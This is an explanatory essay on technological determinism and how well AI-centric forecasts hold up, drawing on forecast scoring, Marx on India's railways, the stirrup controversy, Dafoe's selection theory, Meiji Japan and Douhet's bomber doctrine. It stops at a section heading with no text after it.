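# Technological determinism and the forecasting record of AI-centric worldviews

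## What AI-centric forecasts claim and how forecasts are scored

An AI-centric worldview is the view that the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the main cause of what happens next in economics, politics and war. People who hold it expect most other changes to follow once AI systems can do the mental work that humans do, and many expect this within years. Pluralist accounts give independent weight to institutions, politics, the pace of adoption and the technology itself. The disagreement is a recent version of an older one about technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and is a main cause of social change. Between the two world wars, some writers gave the bomber much the same role that others now give AI.

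How much to believe AI-centric forecasts depends partly on the forecasters' track record. Judging that record requires first settling what they claimed and how to score their claims.

### One variable to explain the rest

A master variable is the single factor from which a framework derives most of its forecasts. *On different worldviews* offers a political analogy in which parts of the left see events mainly in terms of injustice towards the oppressed, and parts of the right in terms of threats to social order. Neither view is obviously wrong, but each leads people to notice some things and overlook others. In an AI-centric worldview, the master variable is AI capability, and people who hold this view focus on forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, testing models for dangerous abilities, and working out how AI systems might take control from humans. This description comes from a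 critic, as the essay was written by someone who admits to leaning towards the other camp.

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplies many AI safety researchers, make a similar criticism. They say their colleagues treat AI's rising test scores as evidence of rising danger without asking how one leads to the other. Some people in AI safety reject this description. They say that many researchers in the field also worry about war, pandemics, inequality and the climate, and consider an AI catastrophe likely enough to work against, but not certain.

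That reply is fair to the people but only partly answers the criticism, because a long list of worries can still have one source. Someone may fear war because she expects AI to upset the balance of power, and inequality because she expects AI to take jobs. A better test is whether an election, a treaty or a new law would change her forecasts if AI progress stayed the same. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a broad agenda organised entirely around AI. He wants the movement to help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, and to widen its work to include the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of human power and the governance of space.

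The strongest version of the pluralist view concedes a great deal about the technology, though pluralism too is caricatured as the belief that AI is mostly hype. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They still expect the pace of social transformation to depend on human and organisational change, because bottlenecks outside the technology limit how fast its capability turns into effects. In their account, technological determinists take AI's potential seriously but neglect these bottlenecks, while defenders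 of existing professions and procedures recognise them and want to keep them.

A determinist can answer that bottlenecks are problems, and that intelligence is for solving problems. A capable enough system could design faster clinical trials or run a factory that lacks workers. Much of the dispute is about whether enough capability would remove the bottlenecks or still be limited by them.

### Capability, effects and strategy

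AI-centric arguments tend to run three claims together:

- The capability claim: AI will become very capable.
- The effect claim: that capability will soon produce vast effects in the world.
- The strategy claim: governments, charities or individuals should therefore organise their plans around AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, accepts the capability claim but rejects the effect claim. He says his optimism about the technology matches the weighted average of what he hears, often from people working in the area. Yet he guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by only half a percentage point. One reason is that slow, heavily subsidised sectors make up a large share of the economy and will adopt AI late. Another is that the weakest contributor to joint work often limits the overall result, and humans will be the weakest contributors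 when they work with a very capable AI. More generally, he told *The Economist*, the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reprinted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

Adding half a point to 2% annual growth would make an economy 2.1 times its starting size after thirty years, instead of 1.8 times. That is a meaningful gain, but far below the explosive growth that many AI-centric forecasters expect. Cowen kept to the half-point figure in a 2026 talk, described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He also presented AI as "plan A" for stabilising public debt, so he gives it a large place in national strategy while doubting that it will transform the economy quickly.

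The strategy claim needs its own premises. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice charity that now concentrates on advanced AI, lists them separately. It expects AI systems able to do most economically valuable cognitive work, probably by 2040 and perhaps much sooner. It adds that such systems could transform the world rapidly, that the stakes could include human extinction, that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and that laws and norms are still unsettled enough to influence. Only the expectation about cognitive work is a capability forecast. The last two premises concern how much an extra person can achieve, and someone could accept the others and still reject these two. Conversely, a planner who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may still work on nothing else if the stakes are high enough and few others are trying.

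### Why effects are harder to forecast

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, such as a test score or a weapon's range. An effect forecast predicts what will follow in the world, such as jobs lost, wars won or laws passed, and depends on a longer causal chain. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products and deciding to adopt them, and argues that each moves at its own speed.

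In medicine, "AI will design promising drug molecules ten times faster" is a capability forecast, while "AI will halve deaths from cancer" is an effect forecast. The second comes true only if people also pay for trials, recruit patients, satisfy a regulator and persuade doctors to prescribe the resulting drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would cut it only to eight. Beyond a certain point, better AI barely changes the date unless someone also speeds up the testing. Kapoor and his co-authors treat this limit as the start of the analysis, because the next question is whether trials themselves can change.

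Forecasting is difficult partly because the chain is long, and partly because people respond to a technology in ways that its design does not reveal. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers did not expect AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots have fed in some users. A forecaster who checked every link in a chain about jobs or elections would have missed both, because they resulted from a different chain of events.

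### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an effect requires five steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, so that success at one gives no information about the others, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

An outcome that depends on five steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely, because all five must happen. This is the main formal reason for caution about forecasts of AI's effects, whether they predict catastrophe or abundance.

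Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities misleads when the steps are correlated. Five steps with an 80% chance each can have a joint chance anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if they all succeed or fail together, and zero if each fails in a different fifth of possible futures. The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, each assuming that every earlier step has succeeded. If early success raises the later chances to 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the product is 58%. Multiplying the steps of a single route also misleads when the outcome can be reached by several routes. Two independent routes with a 33% chance each give a 55% chance that at least one works.

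Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, made the best-known failed forecast. In August 2015 he listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver published as 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote a long postmortem, as Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Peter Bruce argues in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that the stages were not independent, because by the time a candidate reaches the last one, his earlier victories have made it much harder for party leaders to stop him. Yaneer and Taeer Bar-Yam add in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* that every candidate faces difficulties and that Silver's assumptions lead to inconsistencies. If each of seventeen candidates had a 50% chance at each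 of six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would sum to about 27%, although one of them had to be the nominee.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. Besides overlooking dependence between stages and other routes to the outcome, he says, people tend to give every stage a middling probability, which lets a sceptic push any forecast towards zero by listing more stages. He also thinks that people who try to account for success at earlier stages rarely raise the later probabilities enough. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%.

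Yudkowsky received good replies. He had cited Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had found no other route worth counting. He wanted to see whether the approach had helped or hurt in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reply quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time.

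AI forecasters have also broken forecasts into steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies conditional estimates of between 16% and 95% to get a 0.4% chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Conditional estimates allow for dependence between steps, but the result still depends on how much the forecasters adjusted each estimate when they imagined the earlier steps succeeding, and on whether they left out other routes to such AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith also reasons through a chain of premises, ending in catastrophe, but he doesn't assume that AI systems seeking power would get it. Early harm from such systems could prompt product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which might be enough to avert the worst, so one step coming true can make the next less likely. Breaking a forecast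 into steps is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but the final number needs an outside check, such as a direct estimate of the whole.

### Keeping score

A forecast can be scored only if its wording lets people with opposing views agree afterwards on whether it came true. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague for that. "By the end of 2030 the US drug regulator will have approved five drugs whose molecules an AI system designed" is close, but "designed" still needs a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that much AI forecasting offers no such way to settle whether a prediction was right, and they doubt that people will necessarily recognize AGI even after someone has built it.

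Even when a forecast is clearly worded, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether its probability was right. As Bruce notes, improbable events happen all the time, so Trump's nomination does not by itself refute a 2% estimate. Evaluators usually collect many forecasts and check calibration, meaning that about 70% of the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasts therefore also need to beat a baseline, such as the historical frequency or the continuation of a trend.

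The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25 whatever happens. Here are two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, on four imaginary questions about the coming year.

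| Event | Happened? | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a named coding test | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| AI proves a listed open theorem | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Unemployment exceeds 8% | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The economy grows by over 5% | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.41** | | **0.065** |

Ben wins easily, and Ana does worse than someone who answered 50% throughout. But Ana was the better forecaster of capability, with 0.01 against Ben's 0.04, and lost everything on effects. A single pooled score would hide that. (Four questions are also far too few to rank anybody.)

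The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. But the score barely separates very small probabilities, which is a weakness for forecasts of extinction. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the second estimate was a hundred times lower.

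Scenarios are hard to score with these methods. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, a narrative of rapid AI progress over a few years, describes dozens of specific events, usually without giving a probability for each. If twenty independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, there is only a 12% chance that all of them will, so at least one miss is very likely and proves little. Scorers also have to decide which sentences count as predictions, how to treat an event that happens two years late, and whether five misses caused by one early mistake count as five errors or one, so two careful people can score the same scenario differently.

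Pluralists who decline to write scenarios also make predictions that are hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor regard scenario forecasting as meaningful only within the rival worldview, and their original essay attaches no probabilities to its predictions. Readers can still mark some of these right or wrong, including the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. But they cannot calculate a Brier score, which requires a stated probability.

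## The argument over whether technology drives history

Technological determinism makes two claims, one about how technology develops and one about what it does to society, and someone can hold either without the other. AI-centric forecasts draw on both. A capability forecast assumes that progress will follow some foreseeable path, and an effect forecast assumes that society will follow the technology. Critics mostly use "determinism" as an accusation, lately against the heads of AI companies, and few people accept the label. Those who have defended some version of the idea usually hold a milder view than their critics suggest.

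### Marx and the Indian railways

Many later discussions start from Karl Marx's claim in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill gives you "society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Marxists still disagree about how literally to take it. *Marx's Technological Determinism* puts the "productive forces" (roughly, tools, materials and skills) and the "relations of production" (who owns and controls them) at the centre of his theory. Wood (2016), in *History or Technological Determinism?*, gives class struggle the decisive role.

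One sentence about mills can't settle that, but Marx also made a forecast specific enough to check. Marx, in *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, a newspaper article of 1853, reasoned in three steps:

1. British mill-owners want cheap Indian cotton, so they will cover India with railways.
2. A railway network constantly needs parts and repairs, so industry will grow up to supply it, and machinery will then spread to trades that have nothing to do with railways.
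3. Modern industry will "dissolve the hereditary divisions of labor" on which caste rests.

Marx was right about India's railways. By 1900 the country had about 40,000 kilometres of line, one of the largest networks in the world. His prediction about industry was half right. Cotton mills multiplied in Bombay, and the Tata family's company opened a large steelworks shortly before the First World War. But Marx had also written that once machinery moves a country's trains, "you are unable to withhold it from its fabrication". The colonial railways bought most of their locomotives from Britain, and this policy held back much of India's own manufacturing of machinery for decades.

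Caste outlasted all of this. India's constitution banned untouchability only in 1950, almost a century after the first trains ran, and in the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12 only about 5% of women said they had married outside their caste. Factory and office work did loosen the tie between caste and occupation, the link Marx named. But families also maintain caste through marriage, and political parties through appeals to caste voters. Neither depends much on who does which job. Marx had also hoped that railways would help extend irrigation and so avert local famines, but famines killed millions in 1876–78 and again in the late 1890s.

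Marx hedged his forecast by giving no date and by saying that Indians would not enjoy the benefits until workers had taken power in Britain or Indians had thrown off British rule. Both conditions are political, so his forecast was less purely technological than the sentence about caste suggests. Because he gave no date, a defender can always say that the forecast needs more time.

### A fixed order of invention

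In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) tried to work out how much of Marx's idea could be defended. He argued that the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order, in which no society can reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. He gave three kinds of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier. Technology mostly advances in small steps, and nobody in 1700, for example, tried to extract power from the atom. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

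He also offered reasons why there should be an order. People can build only what someone understands and what their industries can make, and many industries have to change together before a machine can come into practical use. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

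This evidence supports an order more strongly than it supports a single path. Simultaneous inventors have usually read the same books and bought the same materials, so their agreement shows what was within reach of one connected community. Progress in small steps is as compatible with branching paths as with a single one, and willingness to forecast doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. It is also easier to forecast what a technology will do than how it will do it. Heilbroner quotes in a footnote the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they also mean that someone who correctly foresaw human flight would still have had 21 kinds of machine to choose from.

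Heilbroner set limits on his claim. Some societies put little effort into invention, and in the others rewards influence the direction of that effort. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the system succeeded only in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. He was even more cautious about how technology shapes society. He argued that a technology requires certain skills and a certain kind of supervision but does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as capitalist countries, so Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. Heilbroner was confident that the computer would bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but would not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He called this position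 "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

He also thought that determinism described some periods better than others. Technology looks like an outside force in market societies because competition drives firms to adopt it and public control over it is weak.

### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

If inventions come in a fixed order, somebody should be able to say what comes next. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that there is a logical limit to this. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs as follows:

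1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second premise. He held that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. For example, someone who predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1800 would already have discovered it.

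Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but many forecasts don't depend on that. A steelmaker who has watched costs fall for forty years can reasonably expect a cheaper process within ten, without knowing what it will be. The argument also doesn't apply to knowledge that people already have but haven't yet used. Steam locomotives had been carrying passengers in Britain for more than twenty years when Marx wrote about India, so his forecast needed no new science. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim about what will happen if a government fixes a price.

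His argument weakens forecasts of a technology's effects more than forecasts of its capabilities, because effects often depend on details that nobody can know in advance. A forecaster may be safe in predicting that someone will invent a much cheaper battery. But who gains from it depends on whether the battery needs a metal that only one country mines, and the forecaster can't learn that from the trend in prices.

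### Testing the stirrup

The best-known determinist claim about a single device comes from the American historian Lynn White Jr. in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). As Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White argued that in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the potential of the stirrup, which braces a rider so that he can strike much harder with a lance. Cavalry became far more valuable than infantry. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel gave warriors land on which to raise them, in return for service. This exchange of land for loyalty and mounted service is the core of what historians called feudalism, and White argued that it spread across Europe with the stirrup.

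Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 with *Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough*. Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Hilton with White's similar claim about the heavy plough. They criticized White's method, accusing him of relying on "a chain of obscure and dubious deductions from scanty evidence", but Hemming dates the collapse of the theory to 1970, when D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published extensive evidence against it. Historians have since tested most of the steps in White's argument separately.

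The dates don't fit the theory. Matthew Bennett, one of the historians Hemming quotes, found no pictures of stirrups in use in the West until at least a century after they had supposedly built the Carolingian empire. Even in the late eleventh century, Norman and French riders were often still throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. England doesn't fit the theory either, because the Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and didn't use them against the Normans at Hastings. The physical mechanism is also weak. Peter Connolly's reconstruction of a four-horned Roman saddle, which Ann Hyland tried on her own horse, showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. When Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance blows in 2016, stirrups added less than 30% to the force, while later saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target.

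White's critics had a rival explanation. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, points out that infantry can withstand cavalry if the men trust one another not to run, which they usually learn through drill. Drill needs a government rich enough to gather large numbers of men and feed them while they train, whereas mounted elites can train their own sons. Horsemen therefore tend to dominate where central government is weak, with or without stirrups.

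Some devices may still have reorganised societies. Historians can check such claims in the same way, by dating the device and the change, looking for societies that had one without the other, and testing whether the device has the effect the theory depends on.

White himself had written that a new device opens a door without forcing anyone through it, and he later stressed how hard it is to foresee the consequences. White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, asked what a clever forecaster could have predicted from the spinning wheel when it reached Europe in the thirteenth century. It was easy to foresee that faster spinning would make linen cheaper. More linen meant more rags for making paper, so a very good analyst might have predicted cheaper paper too. But once paper was cheap, the scribe's wages became by far the largest cost of a book, which gave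 people a reason to mechanise writing. White doubted that anyone could have foreseen that the spinning wheel would help lead to Gutenberg's printing press.

### Autonomy, choice and momentum

People who argue about determinism often mean different things by it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), separated three meanings:

- On the norm-based account, a society values efficiency and output so highly that it stops asking whether it wants a technology.
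- On the unintended-consequences account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls.
- On the law-based account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one sequence of inventions, and society has to follow it whatever people want.

Bimber thought only the law-based account counted as technological determinism. He rejected the account based on norms because people can change their norms, and the account based on unintended consequences because legislation, wars and religions have them too. By this standard, he concluded that Marx was not a technological determinist, because Marx explained history through human motives. Most AI-centric forecasters would not be determinists either, because they expect progress to continue as long as companies and governments want it, which is a claim about motives and rivalry.

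Technology can still escape human control even if no law of history drives it, as the political theorist Langdon Winner described in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). A large technical system works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel, insurance and traffic police. Over time, people also adjust their goals to fit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. A power company that began by meeting demand for electricity may end up advertising to create more demand. People make all of these decisions, but they rarely think of them as choices about how to live.

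Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker disputed the idea of a natural path by studying a single machine, the bicycle, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. When John Boyd Dunlop introduced his air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, sporting cyclists laughed at it because vibration didn't trouble them. Then riders with air tyres began winning races, and the sporting cyclists decided that the tyre was a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the modern low-wheeled bicycle took its standard form over nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, as groups with different problems came to accept the same machine, rather than through a single act of invention.

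The study is good evidence against telling the history of a device as steady progress towards the design that won, but weaker evidence that some other design could have lasted. The air tyre won over the racers because it was faster, and its speed did not depend on negotiation between social groups. Winner complained in 1993 that this kind of research explained where devices came from but neglected their effects on people, including those who had no say in the design.

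The historian Thomas Hughes offered a way to combine the two views, based on his work on electric power and the chemical industry. He argued that society shapes a technical system most while the system is young. As the system acquires factories, along with trained engineers, investors and suppliers who have reasons to keep it growing, it shapes society more. He called this technological momentum. The German chemical company BASF learned to run reactions with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which went into explosives during the First World War. After the war it needed new uses for its plant and specialists, so it moved on to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. Petrol from coal was too expensive to compete with oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, signed a contract with the Nazi government, which wanted a domestic fuel supply. The contract was not inevitable,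 but by then the firm had strong reasons to want it.

### Dafoe's case for determinism

By the 2010s most scholars of technology treated determinism as a mistake. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that they had dismissed a useful family of theories. He began with the word "technology", because some of the disagreement arises when some scholars use it for machines alone and others include the skills and organisations that run them. "Guns created the modern army" is a bold claim if "guns" means only metal tubes, but close to a truism if the technology includes drill, supply and taxation.

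Dafoe's typology then sorts determinist claims by whether they emphasise autonomy, or how far technology develops independently of anyone's intentions, or social shaping, which is how strongly technology changes the way people live. Both come in degrees, so he could treat determinism as a matter of emphasis and ask where a greater emphasis on technology is justified.

Dafoe's main answer is that the two sides study different scales. Someone who studies one workshop for ten years will see arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who studies a continent for five hundred years will see farming, metalworking and firearms spreading regardless of what particular people thought of them. Dafoe holds that both can be right about their own scale. The historian Thomas Misa had noted in 1988 that large-scale histories tended to be determinist and close-up ones did not. The determinism in large-scale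 histories could be partly an illusion, since a history of five centuries has no room for the alternatives that lost. Dafoe therefore needed to explain why choices would matter less as the scale grows.

The reason he gave is military–economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition pushes societies towards the same technologies and forms of organisation. It works roughly like this:

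1. Societies differ in their tools and in how they organise people to use them, sometimes by design and sometimes by chance.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies with less effective combinations lose wars, trade or territory to their rivals.
4. They then copy the more effective societies, or those societies conquer or displace them.
5. The effective combinations spread through the whole system, even if most people would have preferred something else.

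Much depends on the third and fourth steps. Suppose that in each decade a society without firearms has a 20% chance of either adopting them or falling to a rival that has them. After a century, only about 11% of such societies would remain. With the same firearms but weaker competition, the chance might be 2% per decade, and about 82% would remain.

Dafoe presents this as one case of a broader theory of variation and selection, which he calls sociotechnical selectionism. Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle, in which groups of riders did the selecting, can be another case. The more an outcome depends on war and markets, the less the preferences of any one group should matter.

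Medieval and early modern history partly supports Dafoe's theory. Muslim rulers adopted gunpowder artillery, but White notes that they avoided printing in Turkish, Persian and Arabic for centuries, even as their Jewish, Greek and Armenian subjects ran presses nearby. He suspected that Muslim leaders sensed that printing threatened an elite order they valued. Dafoe's theory would predict this difference, because a state without cannon could lose its next war, whereas the harm from lacking presses came more slowly.

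White's history of the cannon fits less well. For about a century after 1326, he argued, cannon were worse siege weapons than the trebuchet, a stone-thrower with a heavy counterweight. European rulers had largely abandoned the trebuchet by 1400 anyway, which he attributed to the cannon's roar and its value as a status symbol. Competition evidently didn't stop them from spending heavily on an inferior weapon for several decades. It also doesn't reliably favour the better device. When the English army officially dropped the longbow for the musket in 1595, the longbow was still technically superior, but England was short of men who had practised enough to use it.

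### Japan as a test

Dafoe used Japan as an illustration, and it is a good test of his argument because the country went from intense competition to almost none and back. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, during more than a century of war between regional lords. By 1600 Japan was close to unification. The Tokugawa family then ruled for two and a half centuries, with internal peace and tightly limited foreign contact. In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships arrived to demand access. Fifteen years later the Tokugawa government had fallen, and the new Meiji government went on to abolish the lords' domains, conscript commoners and end the samurai's privileges. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

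In the determinist reading, guns helped unify Japan. Morillo tested this by using Japan as a control for Europe, where guns and stronger governments developed together too gradually to separate cause from effect. If guns caused the changes in Japan, large infantry armies and more effective administration should appear well after guns arrived in 1543, since they mattered little in battle for the first few decades. If stronger government was the cause, the changes should already have been under way when guns arrived. Morillo found that they were already under way, as regional lords had built more effective governments that could then put guns to good use.

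That is evidence against the gun as a prime mover, but weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism, because competition was selecting for organisation before the new weapon appeared. The lords built stronger governments while fighting for survival, as the number of independent domains steadily fell. Morillo's evidence counts against determinism if technology means machines alone, but it is close to what Dafoe would expect if technology includes organisation, which is a reason to settle the definition before looking at the result.

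The Tokugawa peace fits the theory better. Japanese gunsmiths had once produced firearms in large numbers, but with no rival to fear, the country's rulers had little reason to keep improving them. When the threat returned, change came quickly. In *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, Howell (2024) treats military reorganisation and new technology as contributing to the upheaval, and the fighting as more than its result.

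China is harder to explain. Western navies defeated it in the 1840s, before they threatened Japan, but it reformed more slowly. Comparing the two countries, Smith (1976) emphasises Japan's lasting sense of crisis and its strong central leadership, which made systematic use of foreign help. Outside pressure alone was not enough. Dafoe's theory can accommodate China, because it holds that societies that fail to adapt will suffer for it, and China did. The theory predicts what surviving societies will have in common, but because it allows a country either to adapt or to lose, it is little help in predicting which will happen in a given country, or when.

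Even the survivors may copy only part of what made their rivals strong. According to JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, non-Western countries since at least 1850 have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology. This strongly supports the military side of the mechanism. It also left many rulers with sophisticated weapons in countries at an early stage of economic development, whereas in western Europe weapons and the economy had developed together.

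### What isolated societies invented

Japan and Europe were in contact, so comparing them can't show what societies invent independently. criticalmaas argues in *No True Scotland* that premodern societies provide better evidence of how many paths are possible. Cahokia, a Native American city near modern St Louis, had a complex hierarchy and dominated its region without writing. Neolithic farmers in Britain built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids at Giza, without the kind of state that built the pyramids. The Inca kept records on knotted cords and governed an empire of perhaps ten million people without wheeled transport.

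Isolated societies also converged in important ways. People independently began farming in several parts of the world and developed writing in at least Mesopotamia and Central America. Broad functions such as growing food and keeping records recurred, but the methods varied widely, as Gilfillan's 21 ways of flying would suggest.

A determinist can reply that these cases are too old to matter. In a later essay that criticalmaas quotes, Heilbroner himself said that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent, because no "economic force field" guided it. criticalmaas answers that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier inventions led towards it. Determinists also risk circular reasoning, because anyone who counts a society as a civilisation only if it had writing, wheels and metal tools will find that all civilisations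 converged on them.

Military–economic adaptationism expects societies to converge only where they compete, so divergence among isolated societies doesn't refute it. That divergence still matters because industrial technology has developed only once, in a world that trade and war had already connected, which leaves no independent case for comparison. Every rich country now has power stations and computers, which may mean that only one path was workable, or just that everyone copied the first society to find a workable one.

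### When a determinist forecast should work

The cases point to fairly specific conditions. A forecast that treats technology as the main cause deserves more confidence when:

- the people who decide whether to adopt the technology face rivals, and refusing it would soon cost them a war, a market or their position;
- the advantage is large, and much the same for every competitor, so that it doesn't depend on cheap labour, local law or a particular kind of soldier;
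- the forecast covers many competitors over a long period, and doesn't depend on one country or one year;
- it says what people will be able to do, and leaves open which device they will use;
- competitors can copy whatever else the technology needs, such as training, supply and administration, about as easily as the machine;
- no authority is able to call off the competition.

In 1866, Prussian infantry with breech-loading rifles beat Austrians who loaded from the muzzle. An observer could then have forecast that every great power would have breech-loaders within a generation. That forecast would have met nearly all the conditions, and it would have been correct. Marx's forecast about caste met almost none of them. It concerned a single society and depended on several changes besides the railways, and Indian families faced no rival that would ruin them if they kept marrying within their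 caste.

Forecasts about AI also differ in how many of the conditions they meet. The prediction that rival companies and states will keep building more capable systems meets most of them, at least as long as no government or agreement restrains all of those rivals, while a prediction about unemployment in one country in 2030 meets very few.

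## Bombers and nuclear weapons as decisive technologies

Forecasts about the effects of weapons should be among the safer forecasts about technology, because a country that ignores an effective weapon can lose a war. Between the world wars, many strategists expected bombers to settle the next war within weeks by terrorising civilians. After 1945, some expected the atomic bomb to make great powers try to prevent wars with each other rather than win them. Military historians have generally avoided the term "technological determinism" for such ideas, as Walton (2019) notes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*. Soldiers and political leaders, however, often treat technology as transformative.

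### How Douhet thought bombers would win

Giulio Douhet was an Italian officer who spent a year in prison for criticising his country's military leaders during the First World War. Douhet (1942), in *The Command of the Air*, the English translation of a book he first published in 1921, argued roughly as follows:

1. Aircraft can fly over armies and fortifications, so winning on land or at sea no longer protects the people at home.
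2. Nobody can defend against them. If bombers can choose among twenty targets, the defender needs a force as large as the attacker's at each one, or twenty times as many aircraft in all.
3. Ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each can destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across. A force of 1,000 bombers, with half flying each day, could destroy fifty such areas daily.
4. Civilians can't endure this. They will rise up and demand peace, perhaps before their army and navy have finished mobilising.
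5. A country should therefore put its resources into bombers, strike first if it can, and resign itself to whatever damage the enemy does in the meantime.

Douhet had some reason for confidence, because in 1909, when aircraft could barely fly, he had correctly predicted that thousands of military planes would one day fill the sky. But that forecast was mostly about capability, and his evidence about what bombing would do to a society was thin. Austrian aircraft had dropped about 75 tons of bombs on Treviso in 32 raids over two and a half years. He calculated that the same weight dropped in a single day would have destroyed the city and killed most of its people. He cited a funeral in Brescia, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy plane, as evidence of panic.

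### Britain counts its future dead

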